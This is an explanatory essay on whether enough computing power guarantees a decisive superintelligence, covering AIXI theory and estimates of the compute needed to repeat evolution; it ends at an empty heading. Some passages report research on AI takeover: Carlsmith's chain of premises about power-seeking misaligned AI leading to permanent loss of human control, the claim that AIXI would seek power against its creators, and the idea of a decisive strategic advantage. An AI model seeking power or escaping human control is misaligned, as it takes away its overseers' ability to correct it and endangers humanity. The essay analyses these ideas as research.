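# Does Enough Computing Power Guarantee a Superintelligence That Decides the Future?

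## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Some writers on AI risk expect that sheer computing power will eventually produce one, and others that the first to appear will decide the future of humanity. Joined together, these ideas make an argument with three premises:

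1. Enough computing power to simulate whole populations guarantees a superintelligence.
2. The first superintelligence settles what happens afterwards.
3. That superintelligence is either friendly or unfriendly to humanity, with nothing of importance in between.

Therefore, once anyone has that much computing power, how the future turns out depends only on whether the first superintelligence is friendly or unfriendly.

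Edge's essay *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* makes a prediction close to the first premise, that computers will eventually simulate a human brain and reach superhuman intelligence by brute force, even without a large advance in understanding how intelligence works. The second premise resembles what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) called a first-mover effect in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. This is the idea that the fate of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some key threshold of intelligence. Other writers use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to gain complete control over all rivals. In the third premise, "friendly" means roughly that the system's goals leave human beings well off.

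### Terms

Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a machine that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is three orders of magnitude faster than one that performs 10¹⁵.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, estimates how much computation it would take to simulate human minds. He cites estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for a single brain. At those rates, simulating the roughly eight billion people now alive would take very roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations per second. Bostrom's estimate for the entire mental history of humankind is 10³² to 10³⁵ operations in total. Most of the computation would go to simulating brains, because the simulator need only fill in as much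 of the surroundings as somebody inside would notice. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, enough to simulate all of human history in less than a ten-millionth of a second.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the term this way, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, reserves it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the RAND publication, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median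 for the full automation of labor was 2116.

Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) requires a mind as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument works only if the word has the same meaning in every premise. A less demanding definition makes the first premise easier to satisfy but the second harder to believe, because a system that can outdo a large research institute may still be unable to control everyone else.

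Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people describe it by its speed and shape. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves AI research, so that progress keeps accelerating. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and those its makers intended. It overlaps with friendliness, but a system that does what a tyrant intended is aligned even though it is unfriendly to nearly everyone else.

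### Three readings of the first premise

The first premise leaves open what the simulated populations are for. It has an evolutionary reading, a collective reading and what one might call an overtaking reading, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

On the evolutionary reading, the populations consist of animals or simpler digital organisms, and intelligence arises among them through variation and selection, as it did on Earth. Chalmers reasons that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He also lists possible objections, including that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Evolution on Earth also stopped at human-level intelligence, and the premise requires more than that. Chalmers expects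 engineers to close this gap, because whoever evolves a human-level AI can then improve the evolutionary algorithm and keep running it.

On the collective reading, the simulated minds are human-level from the start, and the population as a whole is the superintelligence. More computing power makes the population larger and faster. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, says that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Whether that population counts as a superintelligence depends on the test. It might pass the test of Genewein and colleagues if the copies were experts and worked well together. It would not obviously pass the mouse test, since Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate and points out that, beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more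 faithfully does not make it smarter. Chalmers does think that emulated brains on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might design something more intelligent than themselves, in which case the population would be the builder of the superintelligence.

On the overtaking reading, nobody needs to run the simulation, because developers will already have succeeded with a method that takes less computing power, such as machine learning, long before anyone can simulate populations. Extra computing power lets developers search a larger space of programs for one that works, and lets them use a less efficient program when they find it. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes an extreme case, the computing overhang, in which hardware improves for years before anyone finds the right algorithms. The hardware to run them on a large scale would then already exist, and control could pass from humans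 to machines quite suddenly.

The overtaking reading is the easiest of the three to accept, partly because it can draw on the other two. Superintelligence comes early if the methods that need less computing power work, and brute-force evolution, which needs much more, remains as a fallback if they all fail. But this reading changes the premise by treating computing power as a sign of how far technology in general has advanced. Superintelligence then depends largely on algorithms that somebody still has to discover. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI, so he distrusted predictions based on hardware trends. Bostrom had also listed software, along with hardware, among the things still missing.

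### How fast computing power grows

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new algorithm does the same job with a third of the operations, its owner is as well off as if the number of computers had tripled. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly factors:

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
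| Computation per dollar of hardware | about 1.5 times |
| Spending on hardware | about 2.5 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 3 times |
| All three multiplied | 11.25 times, rounded down to 10 |

The hardware trend goes back six decades and the spending trend about one. One standard measure of algorithmic progress is the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and studies of language models gave similar results. Tenfold annual growth would amount to a factor of ten billion if it lasted a decade. Genewein and colleagues regard the tenfold figure as conservative and very uncertain. One newer estimate has algorithms improving sixfold each year, which would raise the product of the three growth rates from 11.25 to 22.5, but spending cannot keep growing by a factor of 2.5 every year forever.

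The tenfold figure may not hold for every reading of the first premise, because researchers measured the algorithmic gains on image and language models, and those gains need not carry over to simulating neurons or ecosystems. Without them, growth is 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75 times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulated population needs a billion times more computation than anyone can muster today. That is nine years away at tenfold growth, about sixteen at 3.75 times a year, and about fifty-one if spending levelled off and only hardware improved. Methods that benefit from better algorithms therefore pull further ahead of brute simulation every year, which favors the overtaking reading. These growth rates don't settle how much the extra computation would improve capability, and Genewein and colleagues allow for anything between linear and exponential growth in what the best systems can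 do.

As of December 2026, AI systems surpass humans at many tasks but are not yet general enough to count as AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it. AI has proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force (the forced Navier–Stokes problem), and has produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. It has also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and has found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. For now, work at this level requires frontier models and a lot of money.

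### What "guarantees" could mean

The claim that enough computing power guarantees a superintelligence can mean three things. The weakest is that a superintelligence is possible in principle, because some program would be superintelligent if run on a large enough computer. This could be true even if nobody could find the program. A stronger claim is that somebody will probably build it, which also depends on money, motives, know-how and politics. The strongest is that a superintelligence is certain to follow, whatever people do.

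Chalmers offers a careful version of the middle claim. His argument has three steps: AI at the human level, AI above it, and superintelligence. Each step carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research would count. The definition has to be that narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence.

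He also allows a long time for each step. He expects human-level AI "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later step within decades of the one before. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it before about 2040. So even a philosopher sympathetic to the argument, with its premises laid out one by one, was far from certain. An argument that uses "guarantees" in the strongest sense must rule out war, regulation and loss of interest, which cannot be done with facts about computers.

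### How a chain of premises loses strength

Each premise may look reasonable and the conclusion may still be doubtful. Here are some invented numbers, which serve only as an illustration. Give the first premise a probability of 0.9. Suppose that, if it is true, the second has a probability of 0.5, and that if both are true, the third has a probability of 0.6. The probability that all three hold is

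0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27.

Each premise is at least as likely as not, but the chance that at least one is false is almost three in four. Further evidence could matter more for the second premise than for the first. Raising the second premise's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the probability that all the premises are true to about 0.49, while certainty about the first would raise it only to 0.30.

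*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, sets out a chain of this kind. It assigns probabilities to six premises about what will happen before 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones being true: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do at least about a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the problem grows until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in 2021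 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. His argument doesn't require a single AI to become dominant, because many systems seeking power could have the same combined effect. A person can therefore reject the second premise of the argument from computing power and still think the danger is serious.

Some critics call this kind of multiplication the multiple-stage fallacy. One objection is that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. Another, probably stronger, is that people underestimate how closely the premises are correlated. Someone who expects slow AI progress will give every premise a low probability. If the first premise then turned out to be true, that person would have been wrong about something basic and should raise the later probabilities too. Raising the 0.5 and 0.6 above to 0.7 and 0.8 increases the product from 0.27 to about 0.50. In the forum discussion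 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that the concern was fair and pointed to an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. He still supported splitting a claim into parts, because an undivided claim can hide how many separate things must all be true.

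## What mathematical theory says about unlimited computing power

In its weakest reading, "guarantees" means only that a superintelligence is possible in principle. The theory of universal artificial intelligence gives this reading its strongest formal support. The theory centers on AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that, in a precise sense, no other agent can outperform.

Even with unlimited computing power, somebody must first specify what the computer should compute. Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that such power would make perfect chess trivial, because a program could check every line of play. Driving a car or surviving in nature would still be hard, because nobody has defined those problems exactly. Hutter's specification, AIXI, combines a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with a rule for choosing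 actions.

### Solomonoff induction

Observations alone never determine what comes next. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. So far it has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. A learner who treats all functions as equally likely can only guess. Having infinitely many learners does not help either. If each creature in an infinite population is born with a random function, and every wrong answer kills, the survivors after three days all answer correctly for 4, 8 and 11, but they do no better than chance on the fourth day.

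A learner therefore has to favor some hypotheses in advance. Solomonoff favored those that a short computer program can express. Imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, with coin flips for input. The probability that its output begins with a particular string of bits x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program counts about a million times as much as a 30-bit one. When new data arrive, the programs that predicted something else drop out and the rest keep their relative weights. The probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1) divided by ξ(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

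This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. It requires a longer program, so it gets less weight.

Solomonoff's method has a limited total error on every sequence that a computer could generate. If the method gives probability ξ to the bit that actually comes next, its error on that bit is (1 − ξ)². Over an endless sequence, these errors add up to at most ½ × ln 2 × K, where K is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the total is below 347, so the method can give the correct bit a probability below ½ at most 1,386 times, however long the sequence runs. A similar limit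 holds for random sequences with computable probabilities.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

AIXI uses the same weights to choose actions. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI considers every program q that could be its environment, meaning every program that would have produced exactly what it has seen so far. It then looks for the policy p (a complete plan for responding to whatever happens) that maximizes

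Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q),

where V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect in environment q from now until some chosen horizon. AIXI takes the first action of that policy, observes the result and repeats the calculation. It needs no separate instruction to explore, since an action that reveals something useful raises the rewards it can expect later.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give an agent π the score

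Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

- μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments with computable probabilities in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in that environment.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all the others. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

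No agent can beat AIXI's score. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. It also holds only on average. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent gets a higher expected reward under the same weights, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a game in which a stranger hands you a $10 note each time you say yes and keeps it each time you say no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes, but this time the stranger shoots everyone who does, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive.

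### Why nobody can run AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, meaning that no program on any machine can carry it out. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can generate an endless sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit that the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence has a definite pattern because a program generates it, yet the predictor never learns it. A bigger computer running a better predictor has the same limitation, because the same method produces a sequence that the new predictor never learns.

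*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) uses a similar trick to prove that if AIXI were computable, some computable environment could simulate it and reward only the actions that AIXI does not take.

Programs can approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and with unlimited time the approximations converge on the right values, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given moment. A real system has to answer eventually, and Sterkenburg notes that any computable rule for when to stop makes the system an ordinary computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies.

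### AIXItl and what it would cost

Hutter also constructed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t operations per step. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate this reward. At every step it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

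If a program that outperforms humans exists and meets these conditions, AIXItl will match it. This is the closest the theory comes to the first premise, because an exhaustive search will find the program without anyone having to know how it works.

Running every program up to l bits long, for up to t operations each, takes about t × 2^l operations per step. A 1,000-bit program is 125 characters long, about one sentence of English text, and there are about 2^1000, or 10³⁰¹, programs up to that length. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if every atom were a computer, each would have to run about 10²²¹ programs at every step. Adding one bit to l doubles the number of operations, so a tenfold increase in computing power allows only 3.3 more bits.

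Enough computing power to simulate everyone now alive would let AIXItl search only very short programs. By Bostrom's figures, that simulation would take about 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations per second. Under the very generous assumptions that each candidate program needs a single operation and that AIXItl has a full second for each step, it could try programs of about 80 to 90 bits, or ten or eleven characters. Bostrom's planet-sized computer would get to about 139 bits.

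These figures exclude the one-time initial search for proofs, which takes about n² × 2^n operations for proofs of up to n bits. Hutter expects n to be much larger than l, so this search would normally take more operations than everything that follows. AIXItl could also miss a good program, because a program may act well without being able to prove a good estimate of its own reward.

Some approximations of universal prediction require less computing power. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model to predict text is one such approximation that works within limited resources, and Ebtekar and colleagues also see evidence that frontier AI systems roughly do this. But *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that an approximation can keep its average performance while doing substantially worse on individual tasks. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what real systems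 gain from more computing power.

### The reward and the world outside

AIXI maximizes a numerical reward that comes from outside it. Hutter expected humans to supply the reward, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The equations are the same whether the reward is for curing diseases or for spreading them. The Legg–Hutter score counts success at either, so a high score is no evidence that an agent is friendly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward, although somebody still has to choose the goal. It also notes that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

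AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but knows that nothing in the game can affect them. AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so no environment it considers contains AIXI. It therefore cannot represent damage to its own hardware, a change to its own program or a rival of the same kind. Theorems about AIXI are thus weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, which depends on systems that change their own programs, and about the second premise, which concerns rivals.

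Researchers have tried several repairs. One simple repair has the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this version can fail to learn even a world that merely repeats the agent's last action back to it. But their proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever pick such actions itself. They are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, which uses a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to let the agent reason about a world that includes agents like itself. Algorithms can approximate reflective AIXI better the longer they run, but it still assumes unlimited computation, and how it would handle recursive self-improvement is an open question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to several agents that can reason about one another.

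### Bad priors

Solomonoff's weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This choice hardly affects prediction in the long run. One machine can imitate another with a translator of fixed length, so switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

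The main example is the dogmatic prior (a prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible worlds before it sees any data). For any policy that a computer can run, however foolish, some choice of machine gives about 99% of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An agent that departs can therefore expect at most 1% of the maximum reward, so AIXI will follow the foolish policy for as long as it expects more than 1% from doing so. AIXI never learns from experience that this is a mistake, because this world looks exactly like a normal one to an agent that never departs from the policy.

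If the task is to predict bits, with a reward for each correct answer, and the policy gets one bit in three right, AIXI with this prior does worse than an agent that flips a coin. Leike and Hutter show more generally that a bad choice of machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. If someone rigs the score instead, an agent that does nothing can score close to the highest possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

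Leike and Hutter agree that such a machine would be an unnatural choice, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine, though somebody still has to choose the reference machine. In the 99% example, a translator of about 7 bits lets the bad machine run the reference machine's programs. The translator in the other direction must contain the foolish policy, which may also be short.

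Another reply is to make the agent explore more, as BayesExp does. Whichever machine it uses, BayesExp eventually does as well on average as the best possible policy starting from its current situation. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where the best policy is easy to find because nothing good is left to gain.

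Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative and measure the length of a program given everything the learner already knows. Another method can then predict better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. This makes the choice of weights much less arbitrary. However, the result is about prediction, while the dogmatic prior causes problems when an agent must act to learn what it is missing.

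Some critics doubt the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the Legg–Hutter score. Sterkenburg observes that Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and that the proof of its reliability does not require giving simpler hypotheses more weight.

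The bad priors show that an agent with unlimited computing power can still fail because of its starting assumptions, which computing power would not change, though this does not mean a sensibly built agent would be stupid.

### Limits on any superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any superintelligence:

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light; the energy needed to erase information; maximum speeds of computation; the maximum information that a region of space can hold |
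| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather that nobody can simulate precisely enough |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision |
| Complexity | Problems that take too many steps to solve |
| Logic | Questions that no program can answer and truths that a formal system cannot prove |

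They add that the list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure aging. Complexity limits often concern the worst case, and approximate solutions can work well with far less computation. None of the six keeps machines near the human level. The six matter more to the second premise, since a system that has to wait for experiments and build its own equipment gives others time to respond.

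### How much would be enough

If physics is computable, a human being counts as a computable policy in this theory. For every choice of machine, AIXI scores higher than any computable policy, and so higher than any human. How much higher depends on the weights, as the rigged scores show, but with reasonable weights the gap should be very large. Genewein and colleagues place AIXI above their own demanding standard for superintelligence.

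Computable agents can also get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter prove this with a finite lookup table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation up to some step. Rewards in the distant future count for very little, so an agent that follows a long enough table gets almost the same score as AIXI. Even with only two possible percepts at each step, a table for 100 steps needs about 10³⁰ entries. The proof shows that the table exists but gives no way to fill it in.

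The theory supports the claim that a superintelligent program is possible, with an upper limit far above human ability, but it does not establish how much computing power would guarantee one. If a suitable program existed, AIXItl would need a finite amount that depends on the program's length, its running time and the length of its proof. Nobody knows these values or their upper limits, so any particular amount of computing power might be too small.

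## Estimates of the computing power needed to repeat evolution

Natural selection produced human-level intelligence on Earth in a finite time and with a finite number of animals. If computers could repeat the process, the amount of computation required would help to show how much computing power is enough, which the theory of AIXI leaves open. Published estimates run from about 10³⁷ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, and most of the discussion starts from 10⁴¹. All these figures could be far too low if evolution on Earth was extremely lucky to produce intelligence.

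### The evolutionary argument

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) pointed out that intelligence evolved more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates descend from a simple animal with a primitive net of nerves, and each line evolved large brains and imaging eyes separately. Moravec described a film of an octopus trying to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After many failed attempts, the octopus wrapped three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. He concluded that if something has evolved, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult. He compared this to flight, writing that "with enough power anything will fly." Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, and engineers outdid them within decades once they had enough power.

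Moravec thought that computers were about a million times too slow and that the gap could close in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, suggests instead that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas of the time, and that existing computers might already be powerful enough with good enough programs.

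Chalmers made his version of the argument more precise by specifying that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck must then reject that premise, rather than the inference that human engineers could do what evolution did.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two different arguments here. One is the argument from problem difficulty:

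1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 needs an independent reason to think that engineers are good at finding new methods. Someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need to appeal to evolution, because engineers that capable could solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution to solve.

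The other argument, from evolutionary algorithms, keeps premises 1 and 2 but relies on computing speed rather than the ability of engineers. It holds that computers will soon be fast enough to reproduce, within a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through. This is the evolutionary version of the claim that enough computing power guarantees a superintelligence, at least up to human-level intelligence.

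### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how fast the computers would have to be by counting neurons. They leave out most of what evolution did, since an engineer with electric power doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. Evaluating a candidate brain plausibly requires simulating its development, learning and thinking, and this is likely to take more computing power than any other part of the work.

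Most of the neurons in their count belong to insects. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, the total would be 10²⁴. This is generous, because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans add very little to the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

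A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom want to run a billion years of evolution in one year, so the simulation has to go a billion times faster than life:

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s.

Other models of the neuron give other results. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives the totals in the last column.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole simulation | Total FLOP |
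|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behavior (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons with many separate compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Their inputs support the upper end, but the range should start at 10³⁴. The simple models need 10³⁷ FLOP/s, and the most abstract ones they mention take two or three orders of magnitude less. At 10³¹, each neuron would get one operation every seventeen minutes. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude twice by mistake.

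The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that another century of progress in hardware would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that pace adds about fifteen orders of magnitude. The resulting 10³¹ FLOP/s would just about reach the low end they printed, but it would fall short of the corrected figure, 10³⁴, by a factor of a thousand.

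### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when developers would be able to afford the computation to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she used several "biological anchors", each a guess about how much computation it took to "train" the human brain. The highest is the evolution anchor, which covers all the computation in animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans.

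Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation. Neurons appeared roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode worm, some 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so the total is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

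This is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹, but the two estimates agree less than they seem to. Cotra's figure works out to only 1 FLOP/s for each of Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons. For humans she assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, or about 10⁴ per neuron. At that rate, 10²⁵ neurons would perform 10⁴⁵ FLOP over the same period. Two reasonable ways of counting the same thing therefore differ by a factor of ten thousand.

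Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as the worms in Cotra's estimate perform in two seconds. That is nearly sixteen orders of magnitude less than the estimated total for repeating evolution. Closing the gap would take about 27 years from GPT-4 if physical computing power kept growing by a factor of 3.75 a year, or about 89 years if only hardware improved.

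Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% and set aside another 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Her other anchors range from 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the computation one person's brain does while growing up, to about 10³⁷ FLOP. Her forecast also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power required every two to three years, which is much slower than the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

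### The cost of the environment

Sempere objects that neurons do nothing useful without a world to respond to. A program that learns to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network, and a simulation of evolution would likewise have to keep track of the animals' surroundings. He doesn't know how detailed those surroundings would have to be, but he offers two reference points, the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and simulations of the Earth's atmosphere.

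Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, extended both examples to a billion years. Running Minecraft for that long would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and an atmospheric simulation would take at least 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹. But one copy of Minecraft could hardly provide an environment for 10²¹ worms, so the computing power needed depends on how much detail is simulated for each animal.

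A commenter in the forum discussion of Sempere's post calculated this. If the environment gets 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, less than half of what the neurons use, each of the Earth's 5 × 10¹⁴ square meters gets nearly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and each ten-by-ten-meter square gets about as much as a high-end graphics card provides. The commenter thought this would probably be enough for a very detailed physical simulation. But the same computing power divided among the worms would give each only a few thousand FLOP/s. Giving every worm a modest graphics card of 10¹¹ FLOP/s would bring the total to 10⁴⁸.

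Cotra wrote that programs that play video games currently use about as much computation as the games themselves, and she did not expect the computation needed for environments to grow faster than that needed for the agents in them. If so, her anchor would be too low by a factor of about two, which is negligible on this scale. But those games have few players, and she was not certain that the pattern would hold for richer worlds.

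*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* rejects the focus on neurons altogether. While a child learns, the thing that improves is the brain, so it makes sense to count the brain's operations. In evolution, the thing that improves is DNA. What an animal learns during its life does not pass into its genes, and its neurons matter only as far as they help it survive and reproduce. The heart, the gut and the weather affect survival too. The post therefore simulates everything at the level of molecules, with one operation per atom per second:

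10²⁸ atoms per person × 10¹⁰ people × 10⁶ for everything else × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

The post gives 10⁷⁰, but its factors multiply to 10⁶⁰, the figure Ahuja and Schmidt use. They call the factor of 10⁶ arbitrary and think one operation per atom is far too few. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so each atom would need at least 10¹⁵ operations per simulated second, bringing the total to 10⁷⁵.

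An engineer doesn't necessarily have to copy every molecule, although the point about DNA is correct as a description of evolution. The engineer needs a test that separates better brains from worse ones. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably do this better than a copy of nature. Letting robots evolve in the real world would avoid the computation that simulation requires, but it might take millions of years.

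### A limit from sunlight

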